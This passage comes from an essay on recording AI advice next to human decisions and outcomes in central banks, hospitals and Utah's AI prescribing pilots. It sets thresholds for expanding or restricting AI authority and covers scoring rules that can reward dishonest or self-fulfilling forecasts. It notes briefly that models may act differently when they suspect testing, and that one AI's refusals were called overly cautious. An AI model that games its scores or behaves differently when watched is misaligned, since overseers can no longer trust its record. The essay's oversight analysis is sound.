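| Decision and reason | No change, because of worries about weak banks |
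| Outcome next May | Inflation 3.0%, unemployment 4.7% |

The forecast for no change was close, which is mild evidence that the AI understood the economy. The forecast for the rate rise remains untested. After several years, the ledger would show whether the AI's forecasts for the policies officials chose were reliable, and whether the officials' reasons for rejecting its advice were sound. The data field matters because statistics agencies revise their figures, and advice that looks foolish today may have been sensible given the figures available then.

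The AI forecasts that raising the rate would cut inflation by 0.7 points and add 0.5 points of unemployment, which favours the rise under the stated goal. If the goal counted unemployment twice as much as inflation, the same forecasts would favour leaving the rate unchanged.

The entry should therefore record the goal, and officials should not assume that the AI shares theirs. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, asked language models to evaluate economic policies with varying effects. Their judgements depended most on unemployment, inequality, financial stability and environmental harm, and less on growth, inflation and government debt. A central bank with a legal duty to control inflation could accept all of such a model's forecasts and still reject its advice.

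Researchers can also test some of the skills that good policy advice requires. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates estimates of economic indicators that models make before the official figures come out, so the models can't have memorised the answers. But a model could estimate this month's inflation accurately and still misjudge how a rate rise would affect it.

There seems to be no well-known public case of a government or central bank tracking an AI's policy advice alongside its own decisions and the results, although some may do so privately. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) has some of what such a ledger would need. It assembles dated records of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses to test whether models can predict whom a policy will affect and whether it will help or harm them. However, the models forecast the effects of policies that other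 people devised, and the paper doesn't track advice that officials received and then followed or rejected.

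## Using the ledger to oversee an AI system

A hospital that keeps a ledger can use it to decide whether the AI should act alone, whether staff need training and whether some overrides should require a second opinion. The hospital should write down in advance what evidence would justify each decision. Otherwise, managers can treat a single good or bad quarter as proof of what they already thought of the system.

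### Setting thresholds in advance

Suppose an AI recommends whether to start a drug, doctors make the final decision, and the hospital hides the advice in a random tenth of cases. The hospital might adopt these rules:

| What the ledger shows | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Always following the advice would prevent at least 1 bad outcome per 100 patients, even at the unfavourable end of the range | Lets the AI act alone in a random half of low-risk cases |
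| Showing the advice does harm, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Stops showing it |
| The advice is good, but showing it makes little difference | Trains staff or changes the display |
| Overrides for one particular reason cause at least 1 extra bad outcome per 100 | Requires a second opinion before anyone overrides for that reason |
| The advice probably caused a death or serious injury | Has a doctor approve every case until a review is complete |
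| None of these | Changes nothing and keeps collecting data |

Hiding the AI's advice at random gives only a range for the results the AI would get acting alone, so the rule for widening its authority uses the unfavourable end of that range. Letting the AI act alone in a random half of low-risk cases then gives a direct comparison with the other half, because advice that doctors would have rejected is also carried out.

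The rules make it much easier to restrict the AI than to give it more authority. One serious injury is enough to make a doctor's approval mandatory again, while widening the AI's authority could take thousands of cases. But if the AI is preventing deaths, a long review also causes deaths, so the review needs a deadline.

Limiting overrides by individual doctors is harder to justify. As with bail judges, one person's record rarely contains enough cases to tell bad judgement from bad luck. If a doctor's results look poor, a colleague could review a random sample of the doctor's decisions before anyone limits their overrides.

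Checking the ledger repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the advice has no effect and the hospital tests for one once, at the usual 5% level, it has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. If the hospital tests the growing record every quarter, that chance rises to about 13% over a year. Requiring a p-value below about 1.8% at each of the four checks brings the chance back to 5%. The rule about deaths and serious injuries should apply at any time.

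An average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose the advice prevents 2 bad outcomes per 100 among the 90% of patients who are under 80, and causes 8 per 100 among the 10% who are 80 or older. On average it prevents 1 per 100, so the hospital might give the AI more authority and harm the older group.

It is safer to choose the groups in advance than to test every possible group, because ten separate tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter level would make real harm in small groups easier to miss. It is also safer to widen the AI's authority one group at a time and to keep requiring a doctor's approval for any group with too few cases to judge.

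### Utah's acne pilot

In autumn 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot is open to adults whose acne is not severe, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI uses photographs of the face and clinical data to choose from a list of approved topical treatments.

The AI gains authority in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

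Requiring a physician's approval at first makes sense because the physician can stop mistakes while people know least about the system. But a patient count measures how much people have used the AI, not how well its treatments worked. Acne creams often take two or three months to work, so if 100 patients sign up in the first month, the next stage could begin before anyone knows whether their skin improved.

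A ledger would add a threshold based on results. For example, dermatologists could rate photographs taken after 12 weeks, without knowing who chose the treatment. The AI would move to the next stage only if enough patients had improved and few had bad reactions.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Clinicians are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before making their own decision. In the first stage, physicians could write their own prescriptions for a random half of patients before seeing the AI's, which would show how often the two agree independently.

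Once the AI prescribes alone, the ledger can record the outcome of following its advice, but not how the same patients would have done with a doctor. Sending a random tenth of them to a physician who decides without the AI would fill that gap. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, also hopes to reach people who would otherwise get no care, and for them the fair comparison is with no prescription. The ledger should also include the people the AI turns away.

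Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, shows how the choice of which cases to review can make a system look better. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that when a physician questioned a renewal, a second physician looked at it. The first physician approved of 91% of renewals, and at least one of the two approved of 97%. Because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, the extra review could only raise the figure. A fairer review would also have sent the second physician a random sample of the renewals the first had approved.

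When the physicians disagreed with the AI's refusals to renew, they called the refusals "overly cautious", and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so may well help patients, but the earlier reviews would then cover an older version of the system, so the AI should go back a stage after a major change.

The advocacy group Public Citizen objects that in pilots like these, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Weekly samples usually reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. If 1 prescription in 200 is harmful and a physician reviews 50 a week, the physician has only about a 22% chance of seeing a harmful one in a given week.

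### Harms that are rare, slow or hidden by averages

Suppose people followed an AI's advice in n cases and nobody came to serious harm. The highest harm rate p that is still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Cases with no serious harm | Harm rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

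An AI with a perfect record over 1,000 cases could therefore still have a serious harm rate of 0.3%, and at that rate it would seriously harm 3,000 of every million people it advised. That limit assumes that staff notice every harm. If they notice only half, it doubles to 0.6%.

The limits are much wider for small groups. Inflamed skin can look different on darker skin, so the acne AI might do worse for some patients. If 30 of the first 500 patients had dark skin and none of them came to harm, the rate of harm among patients with dark skin could still be almost 10%.

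Showing that an AI is more dangerous than doctors takes even more data. If doctors seriously harm 1 patient in 1,000 and the AI harms 2, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A ledger of any size can miss harms that take a long time to appear. Suppose the AI mistakes a skin cancer for acne. After 12 weeks, the ledger would show only a spot that hadn't cleared up, and the cancer might not be diagnosed until after the pilot had ended. To catch such cases, someone would have to check cancer records for years afterwards, for the AI's patients and for a comparison group.

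Advice can also be good on average and disastrous in a few cases. An investment strategy might gain 1% in 99 months out of 100 and lose 60% in the other. Its average return would be 0.39% a month, but after 100 months with one such loss, $100 would have grown to only about $107. A two-year ledger would have a 79% chance of showing a gain every month.

The ledger should therefore list the worst outcomes separately, and someone should investigate each one. The organisation also needs limits that apply however good the average outcome is, such as a ban on certain drugs. Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to happen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system under deliberate misuse, although it judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

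### How scoring changes the advice

If a developer trains an AI on its ledger scores, or uses them to choose between versions, the scores will shape the advice. For example, if the ledger counts patients who return to hospital within 30 days but doesn't measure pain, the AI's advice may keep patients out of hospital but leave them in more pain.

Scores can also favour advice that is too safe. If the ledger counts only bad outcomes after followed advice, an AI that sends every difficult case to a specialist will score very well. But some of those patients will wait months for an appointment they didn't need, so the ledger should also count delays and unnecessary referrals.

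Bold advice can score well if people are likely to refuse it. For example, an AI might recommend surgery for a patient so frail that no surgeon would operate. If the ledger scores only followed advice, this hard case stays off the AI's record. If the ledger scores refused advice using the AI's own forecasts, the AI can claim that the surgery had a 95% chance of success. Analysts should instead score refused advice using similar patients' results, where there are any.

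Recent AI models often suspect they are being tested, so their advice in silent mode may differ from their advice in live use.

### Why every action needs some chance

Even a scoring method that normally rewards honesty can reward lying if the forecasts determine which action people take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An adviser knows that solar's chance is really 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind.

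The company scores each forecast once it knows the result:

Score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squared probabilities)

The company pays the adviser for improving on the current forecast, but only for the project it chooses, because it never sees how the other project would have done. If the adviser is honest, the company chooses wind, and the adviser earns nothing because it hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the adviser falsely says wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the adviser earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The lie cuts the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%.

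Chen and colleagues prove that when several advisers forecast in turn, a scoring rule can guarantee that honest forecasts earn the highest expected score only if every action has some chance of being taken. Lying about an action that nobody will take doesn't lower an adviser's score. With a single adviser, there are rare exceptions.

The company could choose the better-looking project with 90% probability and the other project with 10% probability, then divide the adviser's score by the probability of the choice it made. An honest adviser would now earn 2/9, or about 0.22, on average. An adviser who told the lie about wind would lose 0.10 on average, because the company would sometimes choose wind and discover the lie. Dividing by the probability is the same correction as inverse propensity weighting. Chen and colleagues compare the approach to marking one random question from each exam,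 which gives students a reason to prepare for every question.

The drawback is that the company must sometimes choose the project that looks worse. It can make this as rare as it likes, but when it makes a choice that had a 1% chance, the adviser's score is multiplied by 100, so the adviser's pay becomes very erratic. In medicine, doctors can choose at random only between treatments they consider reasonable. An AI's forecasts for any other treatment go untested, and a good score on the reasonable treatments is little reason to trust them.

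Another solution is to ask a single adviser for a recommendation instead of forecasts, and to base the reward on the result. An adviser who got a share of the profits would recommend wind, and the company could always follow the advice. But the company would have no forecasts to check, and the reward would have to reflect everything the company cared about. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring advisers on an observable substitute for the unseen result, but this depends on finding a good one.

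Choosing actions at random doesn't help if the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 30% plus half of whatever probability an AI publishes. A forecast of 60% is accurate, because the bank then has a 60% chance of failing, and it scores an average of 0.52 by the same formula. A forecast of 100% is inaccurate, because it raises the chance of failure only to 80%, but it scores an average of 0.60. The inaccurate forecast scores better because it makes failure more likely, and so makes the result easier to predict.

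In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that any scoring rule that normally rewards honesty can fail in this way. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, they found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the honest one as desired, provided the forecast's influence is limited, but they prove that this is impossible with three or more possible outcomes. A ledger can avoid the problem by scoring only forecasts that nobody saw.

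### Who keeps the ledger

A company that sells an AI has a stake in what its ledger shows. Boutilier, a computer scientist, found that advisers with a stake in a decision usually have an incentive to misreport their forecasts. Companies often do much of the checking themselves. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring its pilot. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its renewals, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has since begun an independent review.

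Splitting the work would be better. The company could supply the advice, medical records could supply the outcomes, and an independent body could hold a copy of the ledger and calculate the results. The company shouldn't set the thresholds alone, since it gains if they are easy to pass.

Outsiders also need to know that a pilot exists. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, independent clinicians now review proposals before they go ahead.

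Privacy limits how much outsiders can see. Nolla's agreement lets it share individual patients' data with auditors the state has vetted, but only after removing anything that identifies the patient. This is hard with photographs of faces, because blurring a face can hide the acne the auditor needs to see. Auditors could instead view the originals on a secure computer and take away only their findings. The thresholds, the number of serious harms and the dates of major changes to the AI can be published without identifying anyone.

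A ledger also lets managers monitor staff. Doctors who know that managers count their overrides may follow bad advice to stay out of trouble. Scoring doctors by whether they clear the AI's own alerts is circular, because it assumes the alerts are right. Reviewers should examine followed advice as often as overrides, and judge both by what the doctor knew at the time. A doctor who followed harmful advice without thinking should face the same questions as one who rejected good advice.

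Ledger records can become evidence in court. If a patient dies after a doctor overrode the AI, the family's lawyer will want the ledger entry for that decision. If the ledger had shown for months that the AI's advice was harming similar patients, the hospital would struggle to explain why it kept using the AI. Organisations therefore have a reason to keep vague records or none. Regulators could counter this by requiring a ledger before they let an AI act alone.

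It isn't always clear who would be liable for a prescribing error. Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company kept to its contract. According to TechTarget, Mello, a professor of law and health policy, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries caused by such errors. Nolla's agreement is clearer on one point, forbidding the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. But that doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame between the company and a physician who reviewed a prescription and missed the error.

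### Why harms caused by AI get more weight

In September 2023, a report on Cruise's driverless taxis found that they caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers doing similar work in San Francisco. About a week later, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the taxis about a year later.

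*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) uses the Cruise case to show how one harm that a human would not have caused can outweigh good safety statistics. Those statistics came from Cruise itself. The accident may not have been the only reason for Cruise's suspension, since California's regulator also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

Lehner and Yeo's main example is an AI that helps doctors find cancer on scans. In their illustrative figures, for every 1,000 patients, the AI leads doctors to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found, a net gain of 15. But a missed cancer often leads to an investigation, while nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. Lehner and Yeo assume that the hospital learns of 80% of the misses caused by the AI but only 1% of the extra finds, so it would hear about 8 of the 10 misses and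 probably none of the 25 finds.

They also assume that a miss blamed on the AI harms the hospital six times as much as a find credited to the AI benefits it. On their scale, the results of the diagnoses alone are worth 0.40 per patient with the AI and 0.18 without it. Including blame and credit lowers the figure with the AI to 0.15, so a hospital that considered only its own interests would reject an AI that was good for its patients.

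A ledger could change this by making the benefits visible. If 80% of the extra finds became known too, the AI's value to the hospital would rise to about 0.25. The ledger would require doctors to record their own reading of each scan before seeing the AI's. Lehner and Yeo suggest something similar for parole, where officials could run a new algorithm alongside the old one. If someone committed a serious crime after release, people could then see which algorithm had advised against releasing them.

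Lehner and Yeo explain why deployers give extra weight to harms caused by AI, but don't argue that they should. There is a reasonable case for it. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and the patients whose cancers doctors miss because of the AI are not the ones whose cancers it helps doctors find. One unusual accident may also reveal a fault in every copy of the system, whereas one doctor's mistake is weak evidence about other doctors. And a harm that has happened is certain, while the benefits are often estimates from a company selling the system.

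But people whose cancers go undetected because a hospital rejected the AI are harmed too, even if no investigation identifies them. In Lehner and Yeo's example, the AI is worth using if a miss it causes counts less than 2.5 times as much as a cancer it finds. A hospital could reasonably choose a weight above or below that, but it should choose before the first accident and publish the figure.
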